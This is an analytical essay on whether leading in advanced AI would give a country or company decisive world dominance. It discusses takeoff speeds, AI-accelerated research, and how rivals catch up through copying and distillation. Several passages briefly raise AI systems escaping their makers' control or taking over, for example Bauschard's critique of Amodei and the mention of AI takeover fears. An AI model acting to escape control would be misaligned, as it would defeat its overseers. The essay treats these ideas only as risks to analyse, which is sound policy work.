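# Does controlling advanced AI give a decisive advantage when rivals have comparable AI?

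## The claim that first access to advanced AI decides the future

Companies in the United States and China are trying to build artificial intelligence that can do the mental work people do, and then AI that does it far better. Many of the people building it, and many politicians, believe that the first country or company to succeed will gain power over all the others and decide what kind of society everyone lives in. Sceptics reply that the runner-up may be only months behind, with AI nearly as good, and that such a small lead has rarely let anyone rule the world. A government's view on this affects what it does long before the technology arrives. A government that expects the winner to dominate has a reason to hurry and to treat a rival's progress as a threat to its survival, while one that expects several powers to have similar AI has more reason to go slowly and bargain.

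### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Some definitions are stricter. *Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), requires a system that matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field and can pursue complex goals on its own over long periods. Superintelligence means AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Politicians who talk of a race usually mean AGI, or just "AI", while the most dramatic predictions of military dominance concern superintelligence. Arguments about one may not apply to the other.

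The debate's central term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the fifth chapter, Bostrom asks whether a single AI project could get so far ahead that nobody else could constrain it. He calls that position a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as technological and other superiority sufficient for "complete world domination". A country with the world's best air force does not meet this standard, and neither does a country that could beat any one rival but would lose to several together.

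Holding such an advantage is also different from using it. Bostrom calls the result of using it fully a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top and no rival able to challenge it. The agency could be a dictator, a democratic world government or an AI system. Writers also use the looser terms "unipolar" for outcomes in which one group holds the power that advanced AI brings, and "multipolar" for outcomes in which several groups do.

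Comparable AI means AI that performs about as well as the leader's on the tasks that matter, regardless of differences in computing power, wealth or arms. Two countries can therefore have comparable AI and still be very unequal, for instance if one can run a hundred times as many copies.

### The claim as a chain of steps

People usually state the claim in one breath, as if the conclusion followed directly from being first. Several things have to happen in between:

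1. One group builds advanced AI before anyone else and keeps control of it.
2. Its lead in time becomes a gap in capability, so that its AI can do important things that rival AI cannot.
3. The gap outlasts copying, theft and independent rediscovery.
4. The group turns better AI into wealth or military force.
5. Rivals fail to stop it while they still can.
6. The group uses its position to impose its own vision of society.

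If any one of these six steps fails, so does the claim, which makes the claim less likely to hold than each step looks on its own. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all six would hold about 26 percent of the time. At 95 percent each, the figure would be about 74 percent. Nobody has measured the real probabilities, and the calculation mainly shows how confident a person must be in each step to be confident in the conclusion.

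The chances of completing the six steps are linked, though. Very fast progress would help the leader at several steps, because it would widen the gap and leave rivals less time to copy the technology or interfere. Wealth and force are also alternative routes, so a leader who fails at one might succeed at the other.

Whether a country's lead in AI lasts long enough to be decisive depends on how quickly the country could act on it. A six-month lead is enough if the leader can disarm all its rivals in three months, but not if it needs five years to build the necessary factories.

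### Who makes the claim, and in what form

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argues that a country can fall behind in one or two technologies, such as stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles, and make up for it elsewhere, but that with superintelligence, "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He expects this dominance to come from faster research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human ones, would make a century of progress in military technology in less than a decade. Robot factories would meanwhile produce drones and missile interceptors in enormous numbers, and the leader's economy might grow by tens of percent a year.

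Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no real advantage in numbers. But he estimates that the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, with guided munitions, early stealth, and better sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

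That estimate depends heavily on the speed-up Aschenbrenner predicts. Squeezing a century of progress into ten years means ten years of progress per calendar year, and at that rate a lead of two or three years would give the margin the coalition had over Iraq. A two-month lead would give less than two years of technology, far short of that margin. For short leads, he relies on a different argument, that in a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an increasing rate, a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The first superintelligences might then be decisive before their owner had deployed them widely, for example by hacking and shutting down an opponent's military. He thinks the advantage would hold even against a nuclear-armed rival, but concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how many frictions might slow all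 this down.

Aschenbrenner, who gave one of the boldest accounts of what a lead in AI would bring, did not think the United States could count on having one. He expected Western laboratories to be well ahead by default, but he considered their security so poor that China could steal their key algorithms or the finished AI itself. He also thought China might well build power stations and computing clusters faster.

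Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the claim while arguing for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he warns that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors, and that safety work needs time to catch up. He proposes outside evaluators inside every leading company, then common safety standards and limits on the pace among companies in democratic countries, then an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. But he wants the United States to keep its lead throughout, which limits how much it can slow down, because projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead.

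Amodei says a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", in a passage that the education writer Stefan Bauschard (2026) criticizes in *The Race to What?*. He gives two reasons. The Chinese projects would run risks of losing control of their AI that American companies are working to prevent. Even if they avoided those risks, they would be in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He does not specify in this passage how large the lead would have to be or how long it would have to last.

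Donald Trump gave the shortest version of this claim on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's call to slow down. When reporters in Ireland asked him whether the industry should do so, he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). A day later he dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax and said that the country must not lose the race, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said that same weekend that losing the American edge over China would threaten national security, a more modest claim that does not imply that the winner gets everything.

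Similar ideas circulate in China. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote in September 2026 that AI had become "the main battleground for global technological competition". That is a weaker claim than saying the victor will control the world. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely shared blog post that comes closer to the full claim, written by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Liu sees society drifting towards one of two extremes, either communism with greatly improved living standards or the world of the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, where a few technology companies hold most of the resources and the best AI while everybody else has only weak AI. He asks readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever.

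Liu fears control by companies more than by countries. He wants the best AI to be open and cheap for everyone, rather than for one group to win a race. If that worked, many groups would have comparable AI, and no single one could dictate terms through its AI alone. The word "forever" in his question matters because a one-year lead for Anthropic would be far less alarming.

### The case of the rival who is only slightly behind

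Most descriptions of AI-enabled conquest set a country that has the technology against one that does not. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that this may be the wrong comparison. They reconstruct the case for racing as resting on four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it while competitors do not brings a decisive strategic advantage; national security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other power is racing or soon will be. Their objection starts with the condition in the second assumption that competitors do not control AGI.

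Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI progress may be fairly continuous, with no single capability level that gives its owner a decisive advantage over everyone with weaker AI. People who favour racing seem to assume that there is such a level, N, and that reaching it would be decisive even against a rival at level N−1. If progress is more continuous, AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival whose AI is at level 15 without being able to overwhelm one at level 29. Very advanced AI could therefore be decisive against countries that have only today's systems but not against a country slightly behind the leader.

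The levels are only an illustration, but technology sometimes has thresholds. A nearly finished atomic bomb, for example, cannot destroy a city. If superintelligence made it possible to, say, break into every important military network within a day, the first group able to do so might win with only a tiny lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say only that it is not obvious that a decisive level exists, and they call it an open question whether anyone could pull far enough ahead without one. They suspect it would be hard, because followers can copy, steal, and sabotage a leader who gets too close to a decisive lead. But they allow that AI that keeps finding more efficient ways to train its successors might open up a large lead.

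Aschenbrenner is closer to them on this point than his talk of "those who have it" suggests. His Gulf War example involves a large gap, and so does his scenario of a rapid intelligence explosion, in which a lead of months matters because AI improves so much in that time. Both sides can accept that a big enough gap would be decisive, but they disagree about how big a gap a realistic lead would produce.

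Whether racing to build advanced AI makes sense depends partly on whether first access decides the future. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the racer's view as a game between two countries, A and B. In each cell of the payoff table, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

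A gets more by racing whatever B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so both race and end up with 2 each, although they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1, arguing that haste makes catastrophes more likely, including nuclear war and loss of control over the AI. Racing is still the better choice in the table, because a side that holds back while the other races gets 0.

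The argument depends heavily on that zero, which stands for living under somebody else's domination. If coming second only meant being somewhat poorer and weaker, it might be worth 2. A country facing a determined racer would then do better by holding back, which would give it 2, than by racing, which would give it 1. If winning without domination were also worth less than the 3 that each country gets when both hold back, racing would be the worse choice whatever the rival did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of such numbers is meaningful, but the order changes if a small lead is not decisive.

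### The missing steps between a lead and domination

Bauschard argues that Amodei's claim about China is "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees with much of what Amodei says, including that it would be reckless for the United States to stop developing AI while China continued, and that it should keep pace in drones, cyber defence and other military technology. But he objects to the jump from "China might lead" to "China could dominate", which he compares to an argument in competitive debating that omits the links between its first statement and its last.

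The word "lead" is vague because a country can be ahead in test scores for its best model, in hacking, in robotics or in getting AI into ordinary use, and different countries may be ahead in each. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Bauschard prefers to ask whether an advantage works reliably outside the laboratory, whether its owner can deploy it at scale, and whether it beats the other side's countermeasures. His example of a worrying lead is a Chinese system that could attack American weapons and infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect, counter or recover from. A ranking of models would not reveal that advantage, which depends on what one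 side can do to the other.

Bauschard also objects that Amodei warns AI may escape its makers, yet writes as though the Chinese state would keep control of the same AI. If AI became strong enough to outweigh factories, energy, alliances and every other source of national power, Bauschard asks, why assume that the government that built it would still be in charge? Amodei does list loss of control first among his worries about Chinese projects, but his military argument applies only if those projects avoid it.

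Bauschard's criticism applies more to Amodei's short passage than to Aschenbrenner, who at least describes how research would lead to weapons and weapons to victory. Readers may find his account far-fetched, but they can examine its steps. Someone may be able to fill the gaps in an argument, but pointing them out puts the burden of proof on the people who want to base policy on its conclusion.

### An advantage, a lasting advantage and a decisive one

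Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one, though they need different evidence. The weakest is that better AI gives its owner advantages, such as more productive companies, better intelligence and stronger cyber defences. Hardly anyone disputes this, and Bauschard accepts it outright.

A stronger claim is that the advantage would last. Even a huge advantage can end quickly. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. A lasting advantage also does not necessarily give a country control over others. The American navy has had the most powerful fleet of aircraft carriers since the Second World War, and many governments have defied the United States throughout that time.

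The strongest claim is that the advantage would be decisive in Bostrom's sense. A group that was ahead for only a few months could hold such an advantage if that was long enough to disarm its rivals or stop their AI projects for good, because no one could then catch up. But a country may choose not to press its advantage to the limit. The United States did not when it alone had nuclear weapons, whether or not it could have succeeded. Aschenbrenner allows that the Chinese Communist Party might behave responsibly with superintelligence and leave other countries alone, though he would not want to depend on it.

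The slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" could express any of the three claims. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the word "race" only when the winner would gain a decisive advantage. They point out that a race needs a finishing line, and that people don't speak of a race for gross domestic product even though every country would like a larger one. If the leader gained no decisive advantage, the countries behind it could still resist it, at least by acting together, and might eventually catch up.

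## How a lead in time becomes a gap in capability

How much a six-month lead matters depends on how much the technology improves in six months. In 1800, a country six months ahead in steam engines had slightly better engines than its rivals. If AI came to improve as much in six months as it once did in ten years, a six-month lead would be as large a gap in capability as a ten-year lead used to be.

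### What six months are worth

One way to quantify this is through algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power a developer needs to train AI to a given level. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that it grows about sixfold a year, so a developer who waits a year can train an equally good system with a sixth of the computing power. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of six) in six months. A rival six months behind could therefore make up the difference with 2.4 times as many chips, which is expensive but possible for a rich country.

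Suppose automated research then makes progress four times faster, so that six months bring two years of improvement at the old pace. At the old rate of sixfold a year, a developer who is still six months ahead has an advantage of six squared, or 36 times, and few rivals could get the 36 times as many chips they would need to match it. But if the lead has shrunk in proportion to the speed-up, to about six weeks, the advantage is 2.4 times, as before.

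| Speed of progress | Lead | Worth at the old pace | Efficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 6 months | 6 months | 2.4 times |
| Four times faster | 6 months | 2 years | 36 times |
| Four times faster | 3 months | 1 year | 6 times |
| Four times faster | 6 weeks | 6 months | 2.4 times |

The general formula for the ratio of computing power is 6^(s × t), where s is the speed-up and t is the lead in years. An AI whose makers are 36 times more efficient is not 36 times as clever, and how much better it would be at designing weapons or breaking into computers is a separate and harder question.

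People mainly disagree about the second column. Aschenbrenner's comparison with the Gulf War belongs in the second row, because he assumes that progress speeds up about tenfold while the lead stays at one to three years. Someone who expects leads to shrink as fast as progress accelerates would put the same race in the bottom row, where the acceleration gives the leader no extra advantage.

### Bostrom's fast takeoff and Christiano's reply

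Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that the speed of takeoff largely determines how many projects go through it at once. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the leading project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts, because competing projects are rarely that close together. If it takes many years or decades, several projects could go through it at once. He thinks either could happen at speeds in between.

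*Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* explains that writers who expect a fast takeoff can skip the question of which abilities the winner would need, because they picture an AI so superior in every respect that they can take its victory for granted. The essay says a fast takeoff is sufficient for a decisive advantage but not necessary, since a modest edge might be enough in a field where attack is much easier than defence, such as biological weapons.

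Bostrom's argument works best if one project's AI improves very rapidly while everyone else's stays roughly where it was. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, doubts this. He argues that before anyone has AI that is very good at improving AI, someone will have AI that is mediocre at it, and competitors will have something nearly as good. By the time the first superhuman system arrives, those competitors will have been using almost equal AI for some time. They can use it to fight back and to do their own research. They can also trade with one another, while a leader that keeps its inventions to itself loses income and access to other people's ideas.

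In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo reports that Christiano expects the future to be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Industrialization made some countries far stronger than others, but it always left several strong ones that kept each other in check. But Christiano told Kokotajlo that a major world power might well pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would tend to take less and less time as progress accelerated. He was more doubtful that a company could do it.

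### Germany in 1910

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture for the sake of argument and argued that a decisive advantage was still possible. He estimated at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would gain the ability to take over the world, even if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed.

Kokotajlo imagined the whole of Germany in 1939 travelling back to 1910 and going to war with everybody. He used the Elo ratings from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90 percent of the time, and guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. He also pointed to warships, where one new type repeatedly made whole fleets obsolete, and to dogfights between aircraft built 30 years apart, in which only a shortage of ammunition would limit the newer ones. He concluded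 that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world at several points in the past three centuries. If technology advanced 10 times faster, the equivalent lead would be three years, and at 100 times faster it would be about four months.

The thought experiment has a problem with supplies. The German army of 1939 needed more fuel, ammunition and steel than Germany could produce alone, and Germany lacked the reserves for a long campaign. In 1910, Germany would have immediately lost its trading partners, and Tsarist Russia could not have sold it the goods that the Soviet Union later did. Kokotajlo's side can answer that Germany would have overrun Western Europe before its economy collapsed and then used the factories there. But the factories of 1910 could not have made enough fuel and steel of the required quality, so the army might have won every battle only until its tanks ran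 out of fuel.

Some of this difficulty comes from the time travel. A country that leads in AI will still have its own modern economy and suppliers around it, though it might lose suppliers if other countries refuse to trade with it, as happened to Germany under blockade in both world wars. A technical lead may also fail to achieve political ends. The United States failed to get the political outcome it wanted in Afghanistan, even though the Taliban fought largely with weapons left over from a war that ended in 1989.

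Kokotajlo also explains how one project could get so far ahead even though the rest of the world combined would surely invent more. He supposes that each project chooses whether to publish its inventions or hoard them. All projects can use whatever is public, but only the leader can use the leader's private inventions. The leader can therefore use more inventions than any other project, even if it produces only a small share of the total. If having more inventions also speeds up research, its lead grows.

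He imagined the top AI companies "going quiet" early in the transition, living on money from investors or governments and keeping their discoveries secret. The leading company starts a year ahead. Spying, leaks and sales cut its lead to six months, but by then six months of progress equals 15 to 150 years of progress during the Industrial Revolution. At the 10 to 100 times that pace he started with, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years, so his range requires progress to have accelerated further, to between 30 and 300 times. This makes his 30-year threshold easier to reach than it would be at the pace he started with.

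### The step that Kokotajlo withdrew

A few months later, Kokotajlo realized he had made a more basic mistake, which he explained in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He still believed that a lead of four months to three years would probably be decisive in such a takeoff, and that leads of this length were fairly common. But he no longer inferred that whoever started with such a lead would keep it through several years of accelerating progress.

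A fixed lead in ideas becomes a shorter lead in time when research speeds up. Suppose one project has 90 more ideas than another, and the follower gets 30 new ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If research then becomes ten times faster for both projects, the follower gets 300 ideas a year and can make up the same 90 in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 900 ideas.

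How much a lead in time widens the gap in capability depends on where the leader's ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares two projects that hoard all their ideas to identical cars accelerating on a motorway slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between the cars, which represents the gap in capability, grows as they speed up, but the lead in time stays at three seconds. If the leader instead makes only a tenth of its new discoveries itself and gets the rest from public research, it is as if a strong wind behind both cars provided 90 percent of their acceleration. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

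With total secrecy, the six-month lead stays at six months and gives a 36-fold gap in capability, while heavy reliance on shared progress shrinks the lead towards six weeks and the gap towards 2.4-fold. Kokotajlo thought that, for a project producing a small part of the world's progress, keeping a three-year lead throughout a slow takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

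He wrote, "My original argument was wrong." When a reader suggested that the core claim had survived, he replied that his corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion. The more projects a takeoff is spread across, the harder it is for any of them to get a decisive advantage.

Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was possible. In his view, doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for a company to gain one. A company might also take over a government through lobbying and activism rather than force. He considered a decisive advantage probably more likely than in earlier periods of rapid change, because leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research. His argument therefore depends as much on how fast rivals can copy the leader as on how fast the leader can invent.

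### When AI research speeds itself up

If AI does the research, a discovery can lead to faster research as well as better AI. For example, if a company finds a way to run its AI researchers with half the computing power, it can run twice as many on the same chips to find the next improvement. An intelligence explosion that comes from this loop alone, without more chips, is called a software intelligence explosion.

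Diminishing returns work against this speed-up, because the easy discoveries come first. Many models represent the balance between the two effects with a number called *r*. Tom Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research input more than doubles what the software can do with the same hardware, which provides enough extra AI labour to make the next doubling come sooner. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

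In a simple version of the model, AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to software efficiency. If the first doubling of efficiency takes six months and *r* is 1.5, the next three doublings take about 4.8, 3.8 and 3 months, and they keep getting shorter until the project reaches some physical limit. If *r* is 0.75, the next three take about 7.6, 9.5 and 12 months. Whether progress speeds up or slows down can therefore depend on a modest difference in *r*, which nobody can measure well.

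Existing estimates of *r* may be too high because some inventions help much only in large training runs. Davidson gives a made-up example in which a design called mixture of experts, where only part of the AI works on each piece of text, barely improves the efficiency of a small run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. Companies have been increasing the size of their training runs while measuring their progress, so some of the apparent gain from better ideas may have come from more chips. During a software explosion, the number of chips would hardly change, so the same ideas would help less. Davidson agrees that this lowers *r*, but guesses that the effect is small because companies probably compare their algorithms every few months, before the size of their runs has changed much. He wants companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

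In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined each year's public recipe for building a model with each year's public training text in small training runs. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Inventing new designs may therefore be the smaller part of the work of improving AI. However, the test covered only small runs and the early stage of training, so it would miss inventions that help only at large scale.

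### The limit set by computing power

The main objection to a software explosion is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the supply of chips doesn't grow, a million AI researchers sharing it may spend most of their time waiting for results.

Ajeya Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) illustrates the diminishing returns to research labour with a standard economic formula in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays the same, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour, so doubling the pace takes four times as much labour and increasing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much.

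Putting that assumption into the simple model makes an explosion much harder. When software efficiency doubles, AI labour doubles but the effective research input rises by only about 41 percent, so growth accelerates only if *r* is above 2. In a stricter model, where every discovery requires a fixed amount of computing, progress would reach a limit that adding researchers could not raise. But more efficient software also reduces the computing that many experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them, which pushes the threshold for *r* back down towards 1.

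Both sides can find support in how companies build AI. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, less than outsiders had assumed. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that capabilities could improve faster as AI took over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs did not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A company can train its finished model with relatively little computing power and still need enormous numbers of chips for the experiments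 that show it how to train that model.

### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Anthropic publishes more than its competitors about how it uses AI to develop AI. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated, from ratings by the company's own models, that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* (2026), Claude also worked with people on more than 90 percent of the research, but no part of it ran fully autonomously. About 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

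Claude is strongest when someone else has defined the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude must speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. In May 2025 Claude made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and closed 97 percent of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models. People are still better at choosing which problems matter, and Anthropic does not know whether present methods can produce AI with that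 judgement.

AI can speed up part of a company's research without speeding up its overall progress as much. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The speed-up shrinks at each stage because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of better AI.

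By the autumn the effect looked much larger. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, in large part because of AI itself (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*). METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year (Ben Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

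At twice the old pace, a six-month lead that did not shrink would be worth a factor of six instead of 2.4. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, calculates that doubling the pace requires researchers to work far more than twice as fast. Training compute is not accelerating, so algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to compensate. She squares that to allow for limited experiments, which gives four to nine times the labour, and raises her estimate to roughly ten times because the easier discoveries are also being used up faster. Anthropic staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

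The estimate of a doubling is uncertain. Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which would be the most useful part for judging whether an explosion is possible. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that such extreme scenarios may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

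Another possible explanation for the jump is that Anthropic learned to use on a large scale the training method behind OpenAI's reasoning models, and that AI assistance had less to do with it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed around the time it introduced them in mid-to-late 2024. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in a 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's speed-up looks much the same but came about a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lends this explanation some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models. METR's findings are also partly compatible with this explanation, since METR thought that factors other than AI assistance had probably played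 a larger part in late 2025.

These explanations have different consequences for a lead. On nostalgebraist's reading, a technique gave OpenAI an advantage for a while, but then Anthropic sped up in the same way and overtook OpenAI, so the faster progress did not keep OpenAI ahead. If METR is right about the present, that may be changing, because a company can use its best AI for research before releasing it. But adding other companies' models to Lorica's figures lowers the estimated acceleration from about 2 times to 1.4 times. METR studied only Anthropic from the inside, so its findings cannot show whether competitors are getting a similar boost from their own unreleased AI.

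## How quickly rivals catch up

A company or country that is behind in AI can skip some of the leader's work by reading its papers, hiring its staff, training on its models' answers or stealing the finished system. In 2026 the best Chinese models were between one and eight months behind the best American ones, depending on who measured the gap and how, although Chinese companies had far fewer chips. Copying partly explains why the gap was this small, and forecasters disagree about whether it would still work once AI does most of the research.

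### Papers, products and people

Published methods are the easiest to copy. A rival can read a paper the day it appears, and a leader can prevent this only by not publishing. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can keep up with them. Published research helps such companies, but it also helps the leaders. For example, the big American companies can use the techniques DeepSeek has published for saving computing power.

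Even a leader that publishes nothing reveals what is possible when it releases a product. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister showed it could be done. A small academic team with limited information about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several companies released their own within months. One of them, DeepSeek, may have trained its R1 model with a tenth of the computing power used for o1, though Epoch AI's figure for o1 is a rough guess.

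Even a rival that understood a new model perfectly on release day would have to do its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader moved further ahead. In practice, it would also need experiments to find out which version of the idea behind the model works. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies, spend much more on computing for experiments than on training their finished models, so they evidently can't copy enough to skip the experiments.

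A rival may also make the same discovery independently, which secrecy can't prevent. A shortage of chips gives companies a reason to try risky ideas for saving computing power, which a leader whose methods already work might avoid. But testing ideas takes chips, and Epoch AI thinks companies with fewer of them will probably make discoveries more slowly overall. Modern language models and reasoning models both came from companies with plenty of computing power.

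Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. A new employer can use it almost immediately, so the main obstacle is persuading people to move. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the United States attracts the most talented ones. Migration between the two countries has therefore probably helped the leader, the United States, more than it has helped China. Job changes do more to narrow the gaps between American companies, whose staff can join a competitor without changing country.

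### Training on the leader's answers

A rival can also send a leading model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. People in the industry call this distillation, although strictly the term involves access to the inside of the model. The rival gets some of the leader's skills without learning how the leader produced them, and it can start as soon as the model is on sale.

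Training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers can work well. DeepSeek did this with its R1 model and several smaller models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored 72.6 percent after training on R1's answers. One with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9 percent, so a model can be too small to gain as much from this training.

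Epoch AI estimates that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar capabilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The savings can be much larger on a narrow set of problems, but distilled models may be weaker outside the tests their makers had in mind. Distillation can't replace the trial-and-error stage of training a reasoning model, so a rival still needs the equipment and skill for that.

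Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, takes a modest amount of data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens. Anthropic can close suspicious accounts, but a determined rival can open new ones. Offering the strongest models only to selected customers, or to nobody, is a surer way to prevent distillation.

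Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, may show what distillation fails to copy. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. In May, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks, or standard tests, but those benchmarks did not measure hacking. A week after that, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They gave it known flaws in the Chrome browser and measured how far it got in turning them into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent, while the top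 American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the difference. That would make sense if American models often refuse to help with hacking, because a rival that trained on their answers would then learn little of that skill.

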